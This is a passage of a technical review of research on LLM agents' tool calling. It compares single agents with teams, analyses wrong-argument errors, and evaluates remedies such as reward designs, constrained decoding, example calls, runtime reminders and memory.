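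- **Thinking tools:** with or without two tools that simply return whatever the model writes, which gives it room for calculations and notes.

An attempt succeeds only if the agent calls the right tools, gets every argument right and reaches the right final decision. The tool check is lenient, requiring every necessary tool but permitting extra read-only calls. A separate strict score requires exactly the reference tools in the reference order.

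On customer routing, Claude Sonnet 4 working as a single agent had the highest overall score, 35.3 percent, but teams made better final decisions. The table gives the ranges for configurations with function calling.

| Customer routing | Sonnet 4, one agent | Sonnet 4, several | GPT-4.1, one agent | GPT-4.1, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right final decision | 72–76% | 84–87% | 79–86% | 97–99% |
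| Right tools, lenient | 42–51% | 15–46% | 29–37% | 16–29% |
| Right tools, strict | 36–37% | 15–17% | 12–19% | 16–22% |
| Required tool missing | 20–24% | 40–70% | 34–41% | 57–70% |

The teams often decided correctly without making the calls that the workflow required. In three of Sonnet 4's team configurations, the lenient tool score was below 17 percent although at least 84 percent of decisions were right, so in at least two thirds of attempts the team reached the right decision with the wrong set of calls. A customer-service team that correctly decides to escalate a complaint but never opens a case would fit this pattern. Dividing this workflow therefore mainly harmed tool selection.

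The time-off workflow gave different results. As a single agent with function calling, Sonnet 4 scored between 32 and 67 percent on the lenient measure but no more than 3.3 percent on the strict one, so it almost always made an extra call or changed the order. In a team, its strict score rose to between 50 and 62 percent, perhaps because the division into stages kept its calls in order. GPT-4.1 did better alone, with a strict score of up to 71.7 percent, compared with no more than 52.3 percent in a team.

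### What the AgentArch scores reveal about arguments

Bogavelli and colleagues checked arguments separately but published only the combined result. Subtracting the overall score from the lenient tool score gives an upper limit on how often agents chose the right tools but supplied wrong arguments. It doesn't give the exact rate, because some attempts with the right tools may have failed only on the final decision.

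| Model and workflow, best configuration | Agents | Right tools, lenient | Overall score | Most that wrong arguments could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, time off | one | 71.9% | 70.8% | 1.1 points |
| Sonnet 4, time off | several | 70.2% | 68.5% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini, time off | several | 70.4% | 67.1% | 3.3 points |
| o3-mini, time off | one | 56.9% | 56.7% | 0.2 points |
| GPT-4o, time off | several | 53.5% | 53.5% | 0 points |
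| o3-mini, routing | several | 22.2% | 22.3% | 0 points |
| Sonnet 4, routing | one | 42.0–50.7% | 35.3% | 6.7–15.4 points |

(The overall score for o3-mini on routing is a tenth of a point above its tool score, presumably because of rounding.)

In all four team configurations in the table, agents that called the right tools nearly always got the arguments right too. Only a single agent shows a sizeable difference between the two. The teams' overall scores did not fall well below their tool scores, which suggests that handovers did not often corrupt dates or IDs in these workflows.

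However, the tool scores may also reflect some mistakes about values. An agent that miscounts the days in a leave request may conclude that the employee's balance is too low and never call the approval tool, which the benchmark would record as a missing tool. The effect of the thinking tools suggests that this happened. They gave GPT-4.1 a place to count days, and when it worked alone with summarized memory, its lenient tool score rose from 53.3 to 71.9 percent.

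Sub-agents with the complete record did barely better than those with summaries, which suggests that values were not lost mainly because summaries dropped dates and IDs. With function calling and thinking tools, the time-off tool scores of the four models that did reasonably well in teams differed by only 1 to 4 points between the two memory settings, and the complete record did not always score higher. On routing, one of Sonnet 4's team configurations scored 42.8 percent with the complete record and 16.8 percent with summaries, but without thinking tools it scored about 16 percent in both settings.

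This is evidence against simple context loss between sub-agents, but it doesn't test the first step of the handover. In both settings, the sub-agent's prompt contains the orchestrator's description of the task and the history, but has no separate place for the user's own words. If the orchestrator changes "back on the 10th" to "until the 10th", a complete record of later tool calls won't reveal the mistake.

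Teams of agents using ReAct did poorly with every model. In teams, Sonnet 4 invented tools, agents or parameters in about 36 percent of ReAct attempts and in none of its function-calling attempts. This suggests that using a format the model wasn't trained on can hurt performance more than dividing the work does.

Bogavelli and colleagues also report that even the best configuration had a 6.34 percent chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a request. That figure is the 70.8 percent success rate raised to the eighth power. This calculation is right only if every request is equally hard, so the real chance is probably higher.

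### More turns on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and nine models. This gave 260 configurations, as one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. In independent teams, agents work separately and the system joins their answers without checking them. Centralized teams have an orchestrator, decentralized teams debate, and hybrid teams do both. All designs had the same tools and average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task.

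| Design | Average turns | Overhead | Tokens available per turn | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | none | 667 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 421 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 184 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 173 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 108 | 45.2% |

The overhead of 58 to 515 percent exactly matches the extra turns, although the paper in places describes it as extra tokens. The token budget was the same for every design, and the fourth column shows that budget divided by the number of turns. A hybrid team has about a sixth as much text per turn as a single agent, so it has less room to work out a value before writing a call. That could produce wrong arguments, but Kim and colleagues measured only whether the whole task succeeded.

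Whether a team helped depended heavily on the task. Here are the results for centralized teams, which use the kind of handover described above.

| Benchmark | Tools | One agent | Centralized team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 7 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
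| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |

Every kind of team did better than a single agent on financial analysis. One sub-agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effects on the business. The orchestrator then combined their findings. Decentralized teams also gained slightly on web research (9.2 percent) and office tasks (5.6 percent).

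All the teams did worse than a single agent at crafting, where each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although finding the recipe took only one call and every agent could already see the inventory.

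Kim and colleagues argue that coordination is a greater burden on tasks with many tools. Their evidence is a regression in which the product of efficiency (success relative to the number of turns) and tool count has a coefficient of −0.096, with a p-value of 0.002. This is weak support because there were only six tool counts, one for each benchmark, so any other difference between the benchmarks could produce the same pattern. When the researchers allowed for this by grouping results by benchmark, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

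The sign of the coefficient doesn't clearly support their reading either. A negative value means that efficiency helps less as the number of tools grows, and since single agents are the most efficient design, that on its own would favour teams when there are many tools. The term that tests the claim more directly, overhead multiplied by tool count, has the expected sign but is not significant (p = 0.211). On the benchmark with the most tools, one agent and a centralized team perform almost the same.

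The best-supported result is that adding agents helps less when a single agent already does well. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45 percent, adding more agents usually brought no benefit.

They also sorted errors by type. *Context omission*, in which an agent overlooks something already established, is the category closest to a lost date or ID. Its rate was 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents, 24.1 percent for independent agents and 8.3 percent for centralized teams. Apparently, an orchestrator that compares its sub-agents' reports can catch more omissions than the handovers add. The rate of coordination errors, such as misunderstood messages, was 1.8 percent in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones.

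The paper reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams. The 17.2 is an estimate based on the text of the runs. Independent agents failed 63 percent of tasks and single agents 53.4 percent, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times.

### When dividing the tools pays off

Long tool lists mainly hurt smaller models, so those models have the most to gain from dividing the tools. Snorkel AI tested this with a team of agents in which a planner passes each request to one of several executors, each with the tools for a single domain, such as science or commerce. With three tools, the team did as well as a single agent or slightly worse. With 100 tools or the full set, the smaller models, especially GPT-5-mini, did better in a team, and the team also cost less to run.

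GPT-5 handled the full set well on its own, and the company warns that larger models can get worse in a team because the planner sometimes picks the wrong executor. The company gives no figures in its text and doesn't score arguments separately.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. A long context makes each step a little less accurate, while a handover to a fresh agent loses some information once. The extra loss that a single agent suffers at step *t* is

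a(t) = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

Here g is the expected loss for a given amount of context, c₀ is the context at the start, k is the text each step adds, and s is the length of the summary a fresh agent receives. Handing over at every step reduces total loss in the long run only if a(t) eventually exceeds the loss that one handover adds. Handing over less often can reduce total loss sooner, because each handover then avoids the extra loss over many steps. If context length had no effect on accuracy, handovers would only add loss.

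The formula is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure either downside in real agents. The formula does show why a single leave request of four calls hardly needs a team, while the session with 30 employees might. An orchestrator could assign each employee to a fresh sub-agent with one ID and one pair of dates, so E-1042 would no longer appear among 29 other IDs. The orchestrator would still have to copy the right details into each of the 30 handovers.

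Teams may also succeed because they use more tokens. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by Snorkel AI, found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in results on a web-research test. Kim and colleagues removed that advantage by giving every design the same token budget. But a team doesn't have to make more tool calls than a single agent. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built on an 8-billion-parameter model made 476 calls, while a single 32-billion-parameter agent made 698 and reached similar accuracy.

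### Calls that a team never makes

In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) counted argument errors in a team of three agents that check invoices. One agent reads documents, another searches and updates a database, and the third coordinates them and makes the final decision. They ran each model on 1,980 invoices, half of them images.

The researchers sorted failures into 12 categories by combining three tools (one that reads text from images, a database query and a database update) with four types of error:

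- The agent doesn't call the tool or writes a malformed call.
- The call has wrong arguments.
- The tool returns an error.
- The tool runs, but its result makes the task fail.

Adding up their counts across the three tools gives these totals for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Failed cases | No call or malformed call | Wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,704 | 1,644 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 845 | 821 | 24 |
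| Qwen2.5-14B | 67 | 65 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 284 | 189 | 94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 0 | 39 |

Most models usually failed by not producing a working call, and rarely because of argument errors. Huang and colleagues read 200 failures to produce a working call by three weak models. In about 68 percent, the agent answered in ordinary text without calling the tool. In the rest, it made a malformed call, for instance with a misspelled tool name or an invented parameter. Failures to produce a working call therefore include some adherence errors.

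Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, always called the tools, but 39 of its 44 failures came from wrong arguments, nearly all in database updates. This pattern fits the selection-adherence gap well, though the gap is only about 2 points because the model succeeded 97.8 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B made no errors.

The framework can show which tool a failure occurred in, but not whether teamwork caused it, because the researchers didn't give the same invoices to a single agent. A model that skips the database update in a team of three might also skip it when working alone.

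### Does coordination cause wrong arguments?

A direct test would give one agent and a team the same model and tasks, then score the arguments whenever an agent calls the right tool. None of these studies reports that comparison. Kim and colleagues compared one agent with several but scored only whole tasks, and Huang and colleagues counted argument errors but tested only a team. Bogavelli and colleagues collected all the necessary data, and their published scores imply that argument errors can't have been common in the teams' best configurations.

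Coordination overhead is therefore a measured cause of extra turns and, on some tasks, of lower success. The claim that it also causes wrong arguments is mostly an inference. The exception is in the builds that Srivastava and colleagues examined, where they traced a faulty program to a message that left out a known field name. However, this was a name in the program's code rather than a value in an ordinary tool call, and the strongest model never lost it.

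The same tracing would work for dates and IDs. A developer who finds 10 August in end_date can check whether the handover message contained the 7th or the 10th. If it contained the 7th, the sub-agent made the mistake, and a single agent might have made it too. If it contained the 10th while the user's message implied the 7th, the error occurred at the handover.

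## What training, tool descriptions and runtime checks change

Developers can test a suspected cause of wrong tool arguments by removing it and counting the errors that remain. Researchers have tried rewarding agents for calling tools, rewarding them for correct arguments, adding examples to tool descriptions, and warning agents mid-task. If a remedy fails, the cause it targets becomes a less likely explanation.

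### A reward for calling tools

*Screenshots or Tools?* tested whether agents would do better if they called tools more often. Its agents worked with desktop software and could either click on the screen or call one of 120 tools. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small model that reasons before it acts, called a tool in only 55 of 309 tasks, although 230 of the 309 had a suitable one.

The researchers trained this model with reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The model attempted each task eight times, and every step of an attempt received a training signal:

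signal = (attempt's score − average score) ÷ (standard deviation × number of steps) + 0.1 × bonus

The score was +1 for success and −1 for failure, with small deductions for long attempts. The bonus was 1 for a tool call that ran without an error, wasn't read-only, and didn't repeat an earlier call with the same arguments, and 0 for any other step.

A new tool call earned a bonus of 0.10 whether or not the attempt succeeded. The first part of the signal was typically about 0.07 in size and was negative in a failed attempt, so a new tool call there received about −0.07 + 0.10, or 0.03. A positive signal makes a step more likely, so training encouraged the call even though the task had failed.

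After 23 training steps, the agent called a tool in 33% of spreadsheet tasks, up from 3%. The increase was nearly as large when the model always wrote its most likely output, so random sampling didn't cause it. But none of the 48 tasks held out of training changed from failure to lasting success, and accuracy on the seven held-out spreadsheet tasks that involved tools was unchanged.

The new calls, including the find-and-replace calls and format conversions described earlier, ran but didn't do what the task required. A find-and-replace call whose search pattern matched nothing still returned a success message and earned its bonus. Under the same scheme, the leave agent would earn as much for submitting a request that ends on 10 August as for one that ends on 7 August, and twice as much for submitting both. It would earn nothing for calling check_conflicts, which only reads data.

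The researchers call the willingness to use tools *adoption* and the ability to use them correctly *competence*. They found that the reward changed only adoption. Training the model to imitate its own better steps had the same result, as did adding tool documentation to the prompt. The documentation tripled calls to the tools it recommended but didn't change accuracy.

They conclude that the remedy is better training data, such as verified tool calls by stronger models, rather than a better reward. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The bonus never depended on whether the arguments in the tool calls were correct, so a reward for correct arguments might still work. The success score did depend on the arguments, but the model received only one score for an attempt of up to 50 steps. Training on that score alone didn't improve held-out accuracy either.

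The argument about data is stronger for the hardest tools, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If a model never writes a working find-and-replace call, reinforcement learning has none to strengthen.

The evidence also comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each configuration once, and the run with the bonus used only 24 tasks. With only seven held-out spreadsheet tasks, they could easily have missed a modest improvement. Other models may respond differently. Before any training, tool access raised this model's accuracy by 4 points but lowered its non-reasoning counterpart's by 5.9.

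### Rewards for names and values

A reward can instead depend on the arguments themselves. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, compare each call with a reference call and add up three scores:

- **Tool names:** the number of names that appear in both the agent's calls and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Parameter names:** the same ratio, calculated for each call and then added up.
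- **Values:** one point for every value that exactly matches the reference.

The total is then rescaled to run from −3 to 3:

reward = 6 × (total ÷ highest possible total) − 3

Correct output format earns a separate point. For submit_leave, which has four parameters, the maximum score is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. A wrong end date loses one point, so the score is 5 out of 6 and the reward is 2.

This formula also gives credit for correct arguments in a call to the wrong tool. Suppose the agent calls get_balance instead of submit_leave, but supplies two of the four parameter names and two correct values. Its total is 2.5 and its reward is −0.5, well above the minimum of −3.

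Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed this credit in *MATCH*. Their reward gives nothing for a call to the wrong tool, 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if all the parameter names are right, and a final 0.3 if all the values are right as well.

| Call | Bonus in *Screenshots or Tools?* | *ToolRL* | *MATCH* | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| submit_leave, ending 7 August | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
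| submit_leave, ending 10 August | 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| get_balance, same employee and leave type | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit matters because training compares several answers to the same request, four in both papers. If all four contain a mistake, an all-or-nothing reward scores them equally and the model learns nothing from them. With separate scores, an answer that gets only the end date wrong scores higher than one that also gets the type of leave wrong. But if all four answers end on 10 August and are otherwise correct, even separate scores are equal, and the model doesn't learn that the correct date is 7 August.

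Qian and colleagues trained four small models on 4,000 examples. In a quarter of the examples, the tools and parameters had random names, so the models had to read their descriptions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 42 to 58.4 percent. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate correct answers to the same examples, its score fell from 42 to 36.5 percent. For Llama-3.2-3B, both methods gave about 44 percent. Training a model to imitate correct calls therefore doesn't reliably fix the problem, although better examples might give better results.

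Qian and colleagues also tested coarser rewards. The table compares their original reward with an all-or-nothing one on the full leaderboard and two of its parts.

| Model | Overall: separate rewards | All or nothing | Older single-turn calls: separate rewards | All or nothing | Declining irrelevant tools: separate rewards | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2% | 36.7% | 78.0% | 76.4% | 56.4% | 12.2% |
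| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 51.4% | 81.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 36.0% | 74.4% | 52.0% | 62.2% | 61.9% |

Separate rewards gave the best overall score for all three models, but the models improved in different ways. Llama became much better at writing single tool calls. The smallest Qwen model hardly improved at that and gained mostly by learning not to call a tool when none was suitable.

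However, declining to call a tool can prevent a wrong argument. In one example, a user wanted a movie ticket in San Jose at 11 p.m. but named neither the film nor the date. The trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model asked for both instead of guessing.

### Does rewarding the values help?

Every reward in that comparison depended on the arguments in some way, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when training ignores them. Liu, Yin and colleagues tested this by adding the three parts of their reward one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 4,000 examples and tested it on API-Bank, a benchmark of tool calls in conversations, with three levels of difficulty.

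| What the reward covered | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.5% | 70.7% | 49.3% | 44.3% |
| Tool name | 64.2% | 73.2% | 62.7% | 37.4% |
| Tool name and parameter names | 69.5% | 77.7% | 67.2% | 45.8% |
| Tool name, parameter names and values | 72.2% | 76.4% | 65.7% | 62.6% |

Rewarding only the tool's name raised the overall score by less than 2 points, and adding the two argument rewards raised it by another 8. This fits *Screenshots or Tools?*, where a reward that ignored the arguments didn't improve accuracy. The reward for values helped only at the hardest level and slightly lowered scores at the two easier levels.

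The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the reward also determined which examples the model saw. After each round, the system used the rewards to estimate how hard each example was and chose the next round's examples accordingly. A model rewarded for tool names alone would therefore have trained on different examples. The choice of examples had a large effect, since training on all of them in every round lowered the model's score at the hardest level from 62.6 to 42 percent, even with the full reward.

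Without that selection of examples, an all-or-nothing reward gave 60.5 percent overall, the *ToolRL* reward 64.3 percent and the *MATCH* reward 66.7 percent. These results support rewarding arguments in detail, but the differences are smaller.

Giving argument values more weight in the reward didn't help. Liu, Yin and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the reward. The split that gave 60 percent to the values scored lowest, at 69.3 percent, and the one that gave half to the tool's name scored highest, at 72.5 percent.

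Both papers break longer tasks into single steps and supply the correct history before each one, so the model practises the next call without having to recover from its own earlier mistakes. Neither reward depends on the order of calls within a step, and the *MATCH* reward has no penalty for unnecessary calls. On the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, the model succeeded 4.3 percent of the time before training with *MATCH* and still only 22.6 percent afterwards.

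This kind of reward also requires a reference call for every training example, but the tasks in *Screenshots or Tools?* came only with a check of the final result. Because values must match exactly, the *ToolRL* reward can penalize a good search query or email.

Other researchers have still adopted the *ToolRL* formula. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) uses it for a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters. *GDPO* (2026) uses it to study training with several rewards at once. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) applies it to small models that learn from a larger one.

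### Forcing a call to fit the schema

*Constrained decoding* prevents schema errors while the model is writing. A model produces text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Software with access to the schema removes every candidate that would break it, and the model chooses among the rest:

new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of all permitted candidates

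With constrained decoding, if a schema lists the permitted country codes, the agent can write "AU" but not "Australia". If the schema forbids extra fields, this would also prevent the invented fields that Ronacher found in calls by newer Claude models.

Constrained decoding can't correct a wrong value that the schema permits. Suppose the right date is August 7, and the model has written "2026-08-" and gives the 10th a probability of 0.6 and the 7th a probability of 0.3. Removing the remaining 0.1, which belongs to text that isn't a date, raises the 10th to 0.67 and the 7th to 0.33. The wrong date is still twice as likely as the right one, because the method divides both probabilities by 0.9.

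Constrained decoding could turn a visible error into a hidden one. Without it, an agent that doesn't have the employee's ID might leave the field out, and the software would reject the call. If constrained decoding requires the field, the model has to fill it in, and it will probably invent an ID unless it can ask the user or call another tool first.

A related remedy is to repair calls after the software rejects them. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested this on 1,000 simulated tasks with planted faults, such as timeouts and changed parameters. An agent that used the schema to repair its arguments recovered from 25 percent of the faults, while one without repairs recovered from none. Yet both completed 25 percent of the tasks, so a better recovery rate need not mean more completed tasks. These agents followed fixed rules and contained no language model, which makes the result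 weak evidence about agents that use one.

Sigdel and Baral also cite their own earlier controlled study, in which schema-based tool definitions reduced interface misuse but semantic errors remained.

### Adding example calls to a tool's description

A schema can require a date without specifying which date the tool expects. In an experiment by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, deleting parameter descriptions made agents less successful, so better descriptions should help. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) recommends including example calls.

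One of the company's examples is a tool that creates support tickets. A request for a dark mode includes a title, two labels, and the reporter's name and ID, written as "USR-67890". A request to update documentation has only a title. From these examples, a model can learn the format of an ID and which optional fields to fill in for different kinds of ticket. A schema often can't express these conventions.

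*Advanced tool use* reports that accuracy on complex parameters rose from 72 to 90 percent in Anthropic's internal tests, which cut the error rate by almost two thirds, from 28 to 10 percent. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks, the model, the number of calls or which kinds of error disappeared. It expects less benefit for tools with a single simple parameter and for standard formats such as web addresses.

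Example inputs might not correct the leave agent's end date. Anthropic's *define tools* explains that developers add them in a field called input_examples, and that each must fit the tool's schema. An example contains the arguments but not the user's request that led to them. An example with leave from 3 to 7 August would show how to write the dates, but not that the employee was due back on the 10th. Describing end_date as, say, "the last day of leave, not the day the employee returns" would address the mistake more directly. Renaming the parameter last_day_of_leave might also help.

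The gain also contrasts with the result in *Screenshots or Tools?*, where extra documentation led to more calls but not better results. The two tests used different models, tools and kinds of documentation, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Example calls are most likely to help when the model doesn't know a convention that the developer can write down.

### Reminders during a run

An agent may need only a reminder to correct a mistake. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tested this with ToolPulse, software that checks each of a coding agent's tool calls before it runs and again after the result arrives. When ToolPulse detects a problem, it adds a message. For example, an agent that had run the same search three times in a row received a reminder and switched to running tests.

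Three models each tried to fix the same 90 software bugs, once without help and once with each of four kinds of message, for a total of 1,350 runs. Three of the problems that ToolPulse checks for are closely related to adherence.

| Problem | Detected | What happened after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | 164 times | The repetition stopped in 80 cases, but in 60 of those the agent repeated itself again later |
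| Editing a file without having read it | 86 times | The agent read the file in 41 cases |
| The same error twice, with no relevant change in between | 110 times, after excluding false alarms and unclear cases | The agent took a useful corrective step in 100 cases |

An agent that edits a file before reading it makes an order error, like one that submits a leave request before checking for conflicts. This error is easy to detect, unlike most order errors, because the software only needs a list of the files the agent has read.

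The table can't show how much the messages helped, because Yang and colleagues didn't count how often unassisted agents corrected the same problems in this experiment. Some agents probably would have corrected them without a message. In a smaller pilot, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated a call on three occasions without receiving a message, and it stopped immediately each time. With messages, it stopped immediately in 58 to 89 percent of cases. The pilot counted two identical calls as a repetition, and it had too few cases to show that the messages did harm.

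The number of bugs fixed hardly changed. Agents fixed 101 of 270 without assistance and between 99 and 105 with it, depending on the kind of message. Repeated calls and unread files may therefore have been minor obstacles on these tasks, since an agent can stop repeating itself and still misunderstand the bug.

A plain reminder generally worked better than longer messages. It led to a useful correction in 68 percent of valid cases, compared with 53 to 59 percent for the other three kinds. But adding an instruction helped when the agent had edited a file it hadn't read. The agent then read the file in 11 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 16 after a plain reminder.

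ToolPulse wouldn't detect the wrong end date, because the pattern of calls looks normal. Yang and colleagues mention another system, Outcome Monitors, which checks each result against a list of expected properties and alerts the agent if one is missing. Such a check could alert an agent that a find-and-replace had changed nothing. It would catch the extra day of leave only if a developer supplied a rule that compares the booking with the employee's stated return date.

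### Learning from earlier tasks

Some systems save what an agent learned from earlier tasks and reuse it. In *tool graph memory*, the system records which tools followed one another in successful runs and uses that record to suggest the next tool. This addresses poor tool selection and ordering but gives little help with arguments. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, tested two such systems with nine open models on two benchmarks, for a total of 18 comparisons per system.

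ToolNet, which shows the agent only the tools that have followed the one it last used, did significantly worse than an agent without memory in 12 comparisons. H-EPM, which shows all the tools but suggests two of them, did significantly better than an agent without memory in four, but on ToolSandbox it called the model 2.7 times as often.

The researchers then varied H-EPM's suggestions on ToolSandbox with three of the models. They also told an agent without memory not to give up until it had tried the available tools. Scores run from 0 to 1.

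| Condition | Mistral Small 3.2 | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| H-EPM | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| H-EPM with random suggestions | 0.571 | 0.663 | 0.553 |
| H-EPM without suggestions | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| No memory, told to keep trying | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.621 |
| H-EPM with the correct next tool | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |

H-EPM did about as well without its suggestions as with them, so the record of past tools contributed little. The gains came mainly from agents making more calls, which a short instruction in the prompt also achieved.

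In the last row, the system always suggested the correct next tool, which directly tests how much correct selection can achieve. The agents still failed 138 scenarios, not counting 10 in which only the final reply was wrong. Hwang and colleagues sorted these failures by the decision that caused them.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't make a necessary call | 59 |
| The agent used wrong arguments | 44 |
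| The agent made an unnecessary call | 22 |
| The agent called a tool too early | 7 |
| The agent chose the wrong tool | 6 |

With selection almost solved, wrong arguments caused about a third of the remaining failures. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers classified a failure that fitted several categories by the earliest decision. For example, they counted a call with invented arguments as unnecessary if the agent should have recognized that it lacked information. The largest problem, though, was that agents gave up without calling a tool they needed.

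Hwang and colleagues then tried what they call *insight memory*, which gives the agents written advice instead of suggested tools. They grouped summaries of earlier runs by similarity, had a model write what to do and avoid in each kind of situation, and added the most relevant advice to the prompt.

Advice can correct the arguments an agent passes to a tool. In one scenario, a user asked how far away Christmas was. With H-EPM, the agent looked up the current time but passed a different, invented one to its next call, and answered 256 days. With advice from insight memory to retrieve the current date and not assume it, the agent correctly answered 108 days. In another scenario, the advice led the agent to ask what a reminder should say, whereas the agent with H-EPM filled in the word "Reminder".

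On two of the models, insight memory recovered 22 of the 29 scenarios that H-EPM had made worse, including all those with argument or order errors. The agents had passed all 29 without any memory, so a method that did nothing would have recovered every one. The comparison shows that insight memory's written advice did less damage than H-EPM in these scenarios, but it doesn't show that the advice taught the agents anything new.

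The full benchmark results are better evidence. Insight memory scored significantly higher than no memory in 9 of the 18 comparisons and significantly lower in one. It required few extra calls to the model. The benefit may be limited to weaker models. On ToolSandbox, GPT-4.1's score rose only from 0.724 to 0.729, and GPT-5.1's from 0.701 to 0.702.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows which part of tool use each remedy improved. It doesn't rank the remedies, because these studies measured different things. The entries for constrained decoding are based on how the method works, not on an experiment.

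| Remedy | Selection | Arguments | Order | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for any new call | Spreadsheet tool use rose from 0.03 to 0.33 | No sign of improvement | Not measured | Unchanged on held-out tasks |
| Rewards for names and values (*MATCH*) | Not scored separately | Whole calls on API-Bank rose from 62.5% to 72.2% | Not rewarded | Multi-turn tasks rose from 4.3% to 22.6% |
| Constrained decoding | Can block nonexistent tools | Prevents schema errors but not wrong values | No direct effect | Not measured |
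| Example calls | Not reported | Rose from 72% to 90% on complex parameters | Not reported | Not reported |
| ToolPulse messages | Not measured | Not measured | Agent read the file after 41 of 86 edits to unread files | 99 to 105 of 270 bugs fixed, compared with 101 |
| Insight memory | Recovered some failures under H-EPM | Recovered all argument failures under H-EPM | Recovered all order failures under H-EPM | Better in 9 of 18 comparisons, worse in 1 |

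Restating known values is a more direct remedy for lost values, and hiding tools until their preconditions hold is a more direct remedy for premature calls. No study in the table scored tool choice and arguments separately on the same runs before and after a remedy, so none shows how much the selection-adherence gap shrank.

Combining remedies can work worse than using one alone. When Hwang and colleagues gave agents insight memory and H-EPM's suggestions, seven of the nine models did worse on ToolSandbox than with insight memory alone. Agents often followed a suggestion to use an unrelated tool or gave up. Insight memory worked better with an instruction to keep trying. Together they raised Mistral Small's score to 0.671, compared with 0.620 for insight memory alone and 0.594 for the instruction alone.
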